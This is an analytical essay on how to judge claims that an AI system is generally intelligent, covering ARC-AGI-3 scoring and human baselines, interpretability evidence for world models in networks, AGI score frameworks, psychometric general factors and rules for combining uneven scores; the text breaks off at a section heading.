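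Firestone suggests giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. For example, some image-recognition networks give a meaningless pattern a seemingly absurd label, such as "crossword puzzle", but people who have to choose from the same kind of fixed list agree with the network more often than chance would predict. Testers could impose similar limits in ARC-AGI-3 by having a different person make each move, using only the recent grids and earlier players' notes. If these players also did badly, a model's failure in the Standard harness would be weak evidence that it can't reason.

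Both sides should agree before the test which harness, tools and budget count. Otherwise, supporters of the claim can blame any failure on the conditions, and sceptics can credit any success to the scaffolding.

### How ARC Prize built the human baseline

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, with about ten people on each game. They received no instructions for the games and had one attempt at each, with a limit of 30 minutes. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 more for each game they finished. It excluded people who had rushed through the games with little effort, and kept a game only if at least two people had finished every level.

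For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by how many moves they took. The baseline is the median, or the higher of the two middle numbers if the number of finishers is even. Suppose ten people try a level, and five finish it in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 moves. The baseline is 40, and the five who failed have no effect on it. Originally, ARC Prize used the second-best player's move count, which would be 30 here. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this let a single lucky run set the standard.

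A baseline of this kind has to leave out people who give up, because they have no final number of moves to include. It therefore describes successful players rather than people in general, which makes it more impressive that Astra beat it on nearly every level. However, the test counts only moves, and a model can do a great deal of reasoning between them.

The score for a level that the model finishes is:

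level score = (human baseline ÷ model's moves)²

If the baseline is 40 moves and the model takes 50, it scores (40 ÷ 50)² = 64 per cent. If it takes 80 moves, it scores 25 per cent. ARC Prize caps the score for a level at 115 per cent, so a lucky shortcut can't dominate the result.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a score of 64 per cent on the fourth level adds 0.64 × 4 ÷ 15, or 17 points out of 100. A model that never finishes the fifth level can't score above 67 per cent for the game.

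ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level, which is 200 moves in this example. In its technical report, ARC Prize calls the effect on scores negligible, because finishing that slowly would earn at most 4 per cent for the level. But players have to complete the levels in order, so a model stopped early also loses any points it might have earned on later levels.

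### "Humans solve 100 per cent"

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, while OpenAI estimates from the published gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public ones. Both can be true, because ARC Prize means that at least two people finished each game, not that any one person finished them all. Its figures for the public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. OpenAI's 48 per cent differs from this completion rate because the score also gives credit for levels finished in an incomplete game and deducts points for extra moves.

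A model's score of 38 per cent looks low next to 100 but fairly close to an average person's 48. When the games launched, *ARC-AGI-3* reported that humans could solve 100 per cent of them and that the leading models scored below 1 per cent. The first figure is the share of games that at least one person finished, while the second is a single model's average score. The comparison exaggerated a real gap, since even the average person's 48 per cent is far above 1. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do "anthropofabulation".

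The pseudonymous critic momom2 goes further and calls the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize picked its measures to get the result it wanted. The baseline does use only people who succeeded, but ARC Prize published that rule and the replays for the public games, which let OpenAI calculate an average. momom2 also objects that the score can't register superhuman play. The cap does hide most of it, but the move counts still show it, as in Astra's case.

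The 48 per cent can't be compared directly with Astra's 99.9 either, because Astra's score is for the semi-private games. ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. The technical report says the private games are much more difficult, while the testing policy says the public ones are harder than the semi-private ones.

### Conditions to report

A score can be impossible to interpret if even one test condition is unreported. The Next Web reported that OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on the benchmark ExploitBench from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent after Astra's launch. The higher figure came from a level of reasoning effort that customers can't buy.

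Anyone who reports a score should state the conditions below, filled in here for Astra's best result.

| Condition | Astra's 99.9 per cent |
|---|---|
| Model and reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra, high |
| Harness and tools | Provider Adapter, which keeps earlier reasoning and summarises long histories; no code or web search |
| Tasks | The 55 semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games |
| Limit on moves | Five times the human baseline on each level |
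| Cost | 18,817 dollars |
| Attempts | One run, the best of six effort settings, which scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent |
| Scoring rule | Square of the human baseline divided by the model's moves, with more weight on later levels |
| Human comparison | About ten first-time players per game; median moves of those who finished each level |

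## Look for evidence inside the model

Even a carefully run test may not show how a system got its answers. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that ignores the game and picks a column at random names a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. A program that counts the discs scores hardly any better. Testers could tell the two programs apart by using positions with full columns, but with a language model they often don't know which cases to use, and examining the network's internal activity can help.

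### Reading a variable and changing it

As a network processes its input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, these change with every input. Researchers have two basic ways to find out what the activations represent.

One method is probing. Researchers run the network on thousands of inputs for which they know some fact, such as whether a square on a game board is occupied. They record the activations and train a small separate program, the probe, to predict the fact from them. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activations contain that information.

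The other method is to intervene in the network while it is running. Researchers change the activations to represent a different fact and check whether the output changes to match. They can also switch off part of the network and see what stops working.

Intervention gives stronger evidence than probing because a network may never use the information that a probe finds. If researchers change that information inside the network and the output changes to match, they have evidence that the network uses it. A powerful probe may also calculate the fact itself from other information in the activations. Interventions can mislead too, since a large change may disrupt a network in ways that look meaningful, so researchers compare their effects with those of random changes.

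### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues used both methods on Othello-GPT, a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Each move in Othello must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares, but did not give it the rules or any picture of the board.

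The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. Memory can't explain this, because a network trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

A probe classified squares as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The same kind of probe had an error rate of 26 per cent on an untrained network, so the lower rate depended on what the network had learned in training. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that were legal on the altered board.

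Simpler probes at first had error rates above 20 per cent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and simple probes work when researchers look for that instead of the disc's colour. A failed probe may therefore mean only that researchers looked for the wrong variable.

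Othello-GPT is a clear counterexample to the claim that training on sequences can produce only surface statistics. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found similar board layouts in seven language models they trained on the game. But these networks may learn mainly what they need to predict the next move. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained an Othello network further to output the whole board, and it often got the board wrong in ways that left the list of legal moves unchanged.

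### Tracing a commercial language model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others, then tested the result by intervening in the original model.

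One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active and contributed to the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model worked out the state as an intermediate step. The tracing also showed a shortcut operating in parallel with this two-step route.

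Another experiment indicates that a model can plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began writing the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line as well as its ending. When the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time.

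The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the successes as proof that these mechanisms exist, but can't say how common the mechanisms are. Some interventions also required unnaturally strong changes to the model's features. For example, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal strength to make the model give a synonym of "small" instead of an opposite.

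### Arithmetic by many small rules

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the answer is near 92, while another determines that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than five, so it works for sums the model has never seen. For much longer numbers, though, the estimate would have to be extraordinarily precise.

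When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. A model's explanation of its method is therefore poor evidence of what it did. But the feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the end times of astronomical observations and the publication years of journal volumes. The model had learned one component and used it wherever that addition came up.

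In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found a larger collection of such rules in four open models, including two versions of Llama 3. They identified the parts that mattered by replacing activations from one problem with those from another, then examined individual neurons, which are single numbers within a layer's activations. For 226 − 68, one neuron responded because the result lay between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of every number in that range. Other neurons responded to different patterns, such as an even first number. The correct answer, 158, became the most likely output because many of these rules raised its probability.

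About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to produce the right answers. The researchers could match 91 per cent of these neurons to a recognisable rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that rule covered, and by less on other problems. This shows that the models used the rules and didn't just contain them.

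Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorised the answers nor learned a robust algorithm. That conclusion is sound for these models under these conditions, but it may not hold for others. Llama 3 8B receives each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that column addition uses, and the researchers accept that models that tokenise numbers differently might work differently. The models also had to answer at once, whereas the model that Willison tested could write out its working, and it added column by column. The activity behind a single token can't show what a system can do when it works in written steps.

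### Taxi routes without a map

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each set of directions contained a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "southwest". A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips.

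The network handled detours badly. When the researchers replaced a random 1 per cent of its moves with the legal move it ranked lowest, the share of valid rides fell from 99 to 66 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent, the share fell to 6 per cent. Another network, trained on random walks through the city, handled detours much better. But the map the researchers reconstructed from its routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real street map.

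That conclusion came from the networks' routes, not their activations. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90 per cent of the time. They then changed the position encoded in the activations to a different intersection, one move from the taxi's destination. The network chose the right move from the new position in 93 per cent of 200 trials, compared with 8 per cent after an edit to a random intersection and none without an edit.

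The network made illegal moves because it lost track of its position on the map. This happened most on long rides that were still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, but the success rate with detours rose only from 63 to 72 per cent.

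The original conclusion holds up better for the networks trained on shortest routes. In one of them, only 13 per cent of intersections met the same standard, and in another, which had the same design as the random-walk network, 17 per cent did. Both networks internally represented the direction of the destination, but they represented the current location poorly. The difference probably comes from the training data, since random walks include wrong turns that shortest routes leave out. Training a network to predict can therefore produce a good map or a poor one, and success on ordinary trips doesn't show which it has produced.

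### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he knew that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on the masses of the sun and planet and the distance between them. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would make the same advance.

Researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to estimate the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its estimates. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. The task was possible, because a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. The network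 had learned to predict orbits without learning a law it could reuse.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received its data. It treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no indication of which were neighbours. Liu and colleagues gave their own network ordinary numbers instead, and added noise in training so that it learned to cope with small errors. Probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly when this network was given 100 earlier positions, but when it was given only two, they could read the force almost perfectly instead.

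The network that seemed to rely on ellipses made more accurate predictions. Orbits really do follow ellipses, so a network can fail to find Newton's law and still have learned more than surface patterns. But a network that had learned only ellipses would predict poorly if a passing star pulled the planet off its ellipse. Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they didn't show that either network relied on what the probes found. They also kept the sun's mass constant, which made the force easier to work out than in the original study.

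Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three 2025 language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the missing forces. Most results were poor. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and Astra is much more capable than any of the three.

### The theorem that capable agents contain world models

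All these experiments concern particular networks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result about any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous". In Othello-GPT, the term referred to a record of the current board, whereas Richens and colleagues use it to mean the probability of each possible next situation after a given action in a given situation.

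They assume a world with a finite number of situations, in which the agent can get from any situation to any other. The probabilities never change, and the agent can see everything relevant. The agent must handle goals with up to n successive steps, and its chance of success on each must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe its choices can then estimate each probability P with an error of at most:

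√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose an action works half the time, so P = 0.5, and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, the error is at most 0.075, and with 10,001 steps it is at most 0.0075. An agent that is competent at long tasks must therefore have accurate information about how the world works.

In the proof, an observer extracts this information by offering the agent choices. For example, a robot might have to choose between getting a sticky door to open at most 60 times in 100 pushes and getting it to open more than 60 times. A competent robot will pursue the more likely outcome. By changing the number 60 and seeing where the robot's choice switches, the observer can work out roughly how often the door opens. This method doesn't work for agents that pursue only immediate goals, and Richens and colleagues prove that such agents need no world model.

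They also tested the method on agents in an artificial world with 20 situations. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to worlds the agent can only partly see, which is closer to the position of a language model working on a firm's computer.

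The theorem assumes the competence that is in dispute, so it doesn't show that any language model has a world model. It also shows only that information about the world is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. It applies however the agent works, so even a vast table like Block's would "contain" a world model if its replies met the conditions. The theorem does mean that a critic can't accept that a system reliably achieves many long goals in such a world and still maintain that it has no information about how that world works.

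### How much the mechanism matters

Some people think the mechanism decides whether a system is intelligent. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board as a sign of understanding, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Others think only performance counts, as in Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI. The disagreement is partly about how to define AGI, which Chen and colleagues' argument left open. If AGI refers only to performance, a large enough collection of small rules could qualify.

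Even someone who cares only about performance has a reason to look inside the model, because the mechanism helps predict how the model will perform in untested cases. A firm that wanted taxi routes through a city full of roadworks should prefer the network with a map, even though the other network is excellent at finding shortest routes. The mechanism matters less once testers have tried the system on a large, fair sample of the work it will do. A good mechanism also doesn't guarantee good performance. Beckmann and colleagues found that smaller random-walk networks made fewer illegal moves than the large one, although the networks' maps were about equally good.

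The same model can also contain both shortcuts and structured models, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it reached "Austin" by two routes at once. Training strengthens whatever reduces the loss, so a shortcut that works in common cases can survive alongside a more general method. A model can also develop abilities at different times. One network that Beckmann and colleagues followed through training learned direction before it learned its precise position. It therefore makes more sense to ask how a model does a particular task than whether it "has a world model".

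For any one task, the following experiments would favour one side or the other.

| Experiment | Result that favours a structured model | Result that favours shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Change an internal variable | Everything that depends on it changes correctly, including on new tasks | Only a few familiar answers change |
| Switch off a component | Every problem that needs the variable suffers | Only a narrow group suffers, such as answers between 150 and 180 |
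| Go beyond the training data | Accuracy holds, or recovers when researchers strengthen the variable | Errors begin where the small rules stop applying |
| Ask the same question in another language | The same features do most of the work | Separate features handle each wording |

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the first kind of result in the language experiment. When it had to name the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 shared features the researchers identified were active in all three languages. Replacing features for "small" with features for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language.

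We can't assume these findings hold for the leading models of late 2026. The taxi networks had at most 1.5 billion weights, the largest model in the arithmetic study was Llama 3 70B, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was a lightweight model even by 2024 standards. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Astra because they don't have its weights, but OpenAI could. It could look for the rule of an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game in Astra's activations, change it there, and check whether Astra's next moves fit the altered game.

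## Decide whether many scores add up to generality

Most definitions of AGI require breadth, but a single test, or a single experiment on a model's internals, covers only one kind of task. Judging breadth requires combining many results, and the rule for combining them can determine whether the model counts as general.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying how people's scores on different tests tend to go together. The list has ten domains, each worth 10 per cent, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

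| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
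| Storing long-term memories | Summarise the ending of a draft read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | Notice that Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the shape that matches a rotated one | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These scores are out of date because Astra came out more than a year after GPT-5. Newer ones are hard to find. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) relied on their table. Hendrycks and colleagues count puzzles like Chollet's as on-the-spot reasoning, so Astra would probably score higher than GPT-5 in that domain, but this could add at most three points to the total.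 The three memory domains account for 22 of the 43 points GPT-5 missed.

A current total would therefore depend heavily on how testers treat memory aids. An agent that keeps notes could summarise yesterday's draft. Hendrycks and colleagues describe very long inputs and search tools as "capability contortions", which use one strength to make up for a weakness, and warn against mistaking these for real breadth. Notes would presumably count as a contortion too. But Brockman regards whether a memory is kept in notes or weights as a detail. The same agent could score 0 or nearly 10 for storage, depending on who is right.

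Suppose a system gets full marks in nine of ten domains and none in the tenth, storing memories. Its total of 90 per cent sounds close to AGI, but the system fails under a rule that every domain must reach human level. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example and say that such a system would have a form of amnesia. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, which supports the stricter rule, although their own total is a sum. They recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total.

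The list of domains matters as much as the rule. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says the list has one clear advantage: psychologists worked out the underlying theory before the dispute about AI, so nobody can quietly drop the domains in which a favourite model does badly. But Hendrycks and colleagues still had to choose which abilities to include. One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and they left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. If they had included those six, weighted all 16 equally, and GPT-5 had scored zero on the additions, its total would have been 36 per cent. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses the same theory for a different generality score, which leaves out memory and speed because a separate measure covers them. Leaving those domains out of the table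 would raise GPT-5 to 46 points out of 60, or 77 per cent.

Full marks require mastery of everything on the list, which a typical graduate doesn't have, so a score of 57 per cent doesn't mean that a system has a little over half the abilities of an ordinary educated person. The score also doesn't measure how much work is left. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) took it to suggest that AI was already halfway to AGI. Khoja, who helped create the score, gave a 50 per cent chance that a system would reach 95 per cent by the end of 2028 and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 also reaches 95 per cent in late 2028. But the storage score didn't rise between those two models, so extending the line to 95 per cent assumes progress in a domain that had shown none.

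### Profiles instead of a total

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid combining scores into a single total. Their framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

Testers would first give the system many tasks for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues want the tasks to be secret, and want a third party to check the tasks and the results. The format should vary too, so that a system can't do well just because multiple-choice questions suit it. The testers would then give the same tasks to their representative sample of adults and work out what share of the sample the system beats on each faculty. If it beats 820 of 1,000 adults at reasoning and 310 at learning, its profile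 shows the 82nd and 31st percentiles. Averaging the two would give about the 57th percentile and hide the weakness in learning.

The two frameworks would sometimes rate the same system differently. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of the total score, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues also judge memory by how well a system keeps track of information, however it does so. An agent with good notes might therefore do very well on memory in their profile but get no credit for it in the AGI score.

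So far, though, the framework is a plan, and the paper profiles only three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the good tests of other faculties are public, so models may have trained on them. In March 2026, the team announced a competition with 200,000 dollars in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions, with results due on 1 June. To produce a profile, someone still has to give the tests to a real model and to the adults. Until then, nobody can cite the framework as evidence that Astra is or isn't AGI.

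### Spearman's general factor

Psychologists often mean something different by "general intelligence". In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general factor, which he called *g*, was responsible.

To calculate the general factor, researchers usually look for the weighted total of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between test takers. If there are K tests and each pair has the same correlation r, which is zero or positive, the share of the variation it captures is:

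share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

With four unrelated tests, r is 0 and the share is 25 per cent. If r is 0.9 across the four tests, the share is 92.5 per cent. In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in test scores.

A large share is a statistical pattern that several different causes could produce. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores correlate because different tests share some of them. Abilities may also help each other grow, as reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier. On the last two views, the general factor summarises the scores without causing them, much as a cost-of-living index summarises prices.

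Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied this method to language models. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. To compare periods, he left out the science benchmark and used the other four.

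| Benchmarks and period | Models | Share captured by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Five benchmarks, all periods | 19 | 90% |
| Four benchmarks, 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| Four benchmarks, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| Four benchmarks, April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| Four benchmarks, September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer sees the fall from 92 to 64 per cent as a sign that models became more specialised, especially once developers began to train them to reason at length. He accepts that four models are too few to confirm this. The best models were also close to full marks on some of these benchmarks by then, so small accidental differences would have made up more of the remaining variation, which could also explain the fall.

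Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores on the five benchmarks and found that the remainders were mostly negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. He concludes that models gain in one area at the expense of another, but the average doesn't support that. When five tests contribute about equally to the general factor, each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, so the average correlation will be near −1/4 with or without a trade-off. The individual pairs are more informative. Remainders for competition mathematics and advanced science were still positively correlated, as were those for school mathematics and programming, which suggests at least two kinds of ability underneath the general factor.

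A more basic problem is that a general factor describes how systems differ, not what any of them can do. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 out of 100 in mathematics, and 1, 2 and 3 in planning. The scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor captures all the variation, but none of the models can plan. Krakauer is right that language models exhibit general intelligence "in strictly psychometric terms", but a model could still have gaps that rule it out as AGI.

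### Other causes of the same pattern

Developers try to improve everything with each release, so later language models beat earlier ones at both law and programming even if the two skills are unrelated. Similarly, among children aged four to twelve, the taller ones know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Krakauer checked for this effect by fitting a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only how far each model was above or below it. The general factor's share on the five benchmarks fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so steady improvement explains only part of the pattern.

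Models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a public leaderboard of open models and found that the dominant factor in the models' scores seemed to be mostly a stand-in for the number of weights. A bigger network might reason better about everything or just remember more, and we can't tell which from the factor.

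Shared training data has a similar effect. Most developers use overlapping internet text, and a model that has absorbed more of it will know more law and more biology without any single ability that connects the two. The largest of these studies, by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac in 2024, fits this explanation. It covered 591 models and 12 tests, and its general factor captured about 66 per cent of the variation. According to Krakauer, they concluded that the models showed achievement rather than intelligence, because the results resembled accumulated knowledge more than an ability to solve new problems.

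They also looked for four broader groups of abilities beneath the general factor, as in the human theory, but Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that the groups they found weren't interpretable. The abilities that psychologists separate in people may not be separate in a language model. A list such as the one Hendrycks and colleagues use can still serve as a checklist, but it doesn't necessarily describe how a model is organised.

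*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) examined 36 models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. In the subjects with enough questions, the models ranked much as they did overall, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.92. If scores are this closely related, success in many subjects is weaker evidence of breadth than it seems, because each subject's score partly repeats the same evidence.

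Reynolds explains why testing more subjects may not help at all. A model that passes tests in law, mathematics, programming and spatial puzzles may be generally capable, or it may be good only at short questions in a familiar format that contain everything needed for the answer. Either would produce the same scores, even if testers added chemistry. To tell which is true, testers have to change what the tests have in common, for example by using tasks that last for weeks or in which the facts change along the way.

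### Rules for combining uneven scores

Suppose one system scores 70 out of 100 in all ten domains, while another scores 95 in nine domains and 5 in storing memories.

| Rule | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 70 | 86 |
| Geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together) | 70 | 71 |
| Harmonic mean (ten divided by the sum of 1 ÷ each score) | 70 | 34 |
| Minimum | 70 | 5 |
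| Domains above the human median, if the median adult scores 60 in each | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Domains above the human median, if the median adult scores 75 in each | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The uneven system has a much higher average score than the even system but a much lower minimum. The percentile results also depend on how people score. If the median adult scores 60, only the even system beats the median in every domain. If the median adult scores 75, neither system does, and the even system is below the median in every domain.

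*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats the first four rules as versions of one formula for n scores x:

combined score = (sum of xᵖ ÷ n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. It is 1 for the average and −1 for the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p becomes more and more negative. The paper warns that the average can hide a catastrophic weakness, while the minimum changes only when the weakest domain improves. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the average rose from 27 to 57 although neither model could store memories. The minimum is 0 for both models, so it doesn't reflect two years of progress in other domains.

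No rule for combining scores is right for every purpose, because tasks combine abilities in different ways. We can treat each domain's score as the percentage chance that the system does that domain's part of a task correctly, and assume that failures in different domains are independent.

| Abilities the task needs | Even system succeeds | Uneven system succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One domain, chosen at random | 70% | 86% |
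| Three domains, chosen at random | 34% | 61% |
| Storing memories and two others | 34% | 5% |
| All ten | 3% | 3% |

The average is the better measure when each task needs only one ability, and the geometric mean is better when each task needs all ten. Most work falls between these two cases. The uneven system would be the better choice for answering a stream of unrelated questions, but it would be nearly useless for a project in which each day's work builds on the previous day's.

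Some failures also can't be offset by strengths elsewhere. Reynolds gives the example of a law firm that won't accept a memo with an untraceable citation, however good the rest is, so an average that includes mathematics is irrelevant to such a firm.

Reporting a profile leaves this choice to the reader, but each score in a profile is still an average over many questions, so it can stay nearly the same even when the system's answers change. Reynolds describes an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, scores on individual questions changed by an average of nearly seven percentage points, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out, and the overall score changed by less than one point.

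### Whether a severe gap defeats the claim

Burnell and colleagues think a system clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence if it lags behind people in even one of the ten faculties they list. The best argument for this view is that abilities depend on each other. Understanding a film, for instance, takes vision, hearing and working memory together, so one weak ability can spoil tasks that seem to be about something else. People have gaps too, and many adults can't do calculus, but a model may lack an ability that nearly all adults have, such as remembering a conversation from yesterday. Colleagues can also help a forgetful person in an office, while ten copies of the same model can't help each other in this way because they all forget in the same way.

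People can have severe gaps too. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, and few people would say that he lacked general intelligence. Chen and colleagues could cite him to support their view that general intelligence doesn't require every ability. People would also look uneven if the list of abilities were based on what machines do well instead of what people do well. Burnell and colleagues note that some AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving the world through laser scans.

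The comparison with Molaison supports the case for generality only under some definitions. He could reason and hold a conversation, but he couldn't live independently or hold an ordinary job without close supervision. A severe memory gap is therefore compatible with general intelligence as Chen and colleagues define it. But it counts heavily against a claim based on the definition in OpenAI's charter, because so much paid work depends on remembering what happened last week. It also rules out any claim that a system matches people in every faculty, whatever its other scores.

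Testers can find out whether the gap still matters once the system has ordinary aids. They could give Piet's forgetful agent a notebook to keep for itself, give the same to experienced office workers who are new to the firm, and set both a six-week project in which later tasks depend on corrections made in earlier ones. If the agent did as well as the median worker, its lack of built-in memory would be a poor reason to deny that it can do the job. If it kept repeating mistakes after people had corrected them, high scores in the other nine domains wouldn't make up for that.

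## Recognise replies that no result could refute

Suppose Piet's forgetful agent, using only its own notebook, finishes the six-week office project as well as the median worker. Piet could accept that its lack of built-in memory doesn't matter for this job, or reply that the corrections happened to be easy to write down. If the agent failed instead, Ruth could blame the notebook's design. Either reply might be right. But if Ruth or Piet would make such a reply to every possible result, no test can count against their claim.

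### How a claim survives a failed prediction

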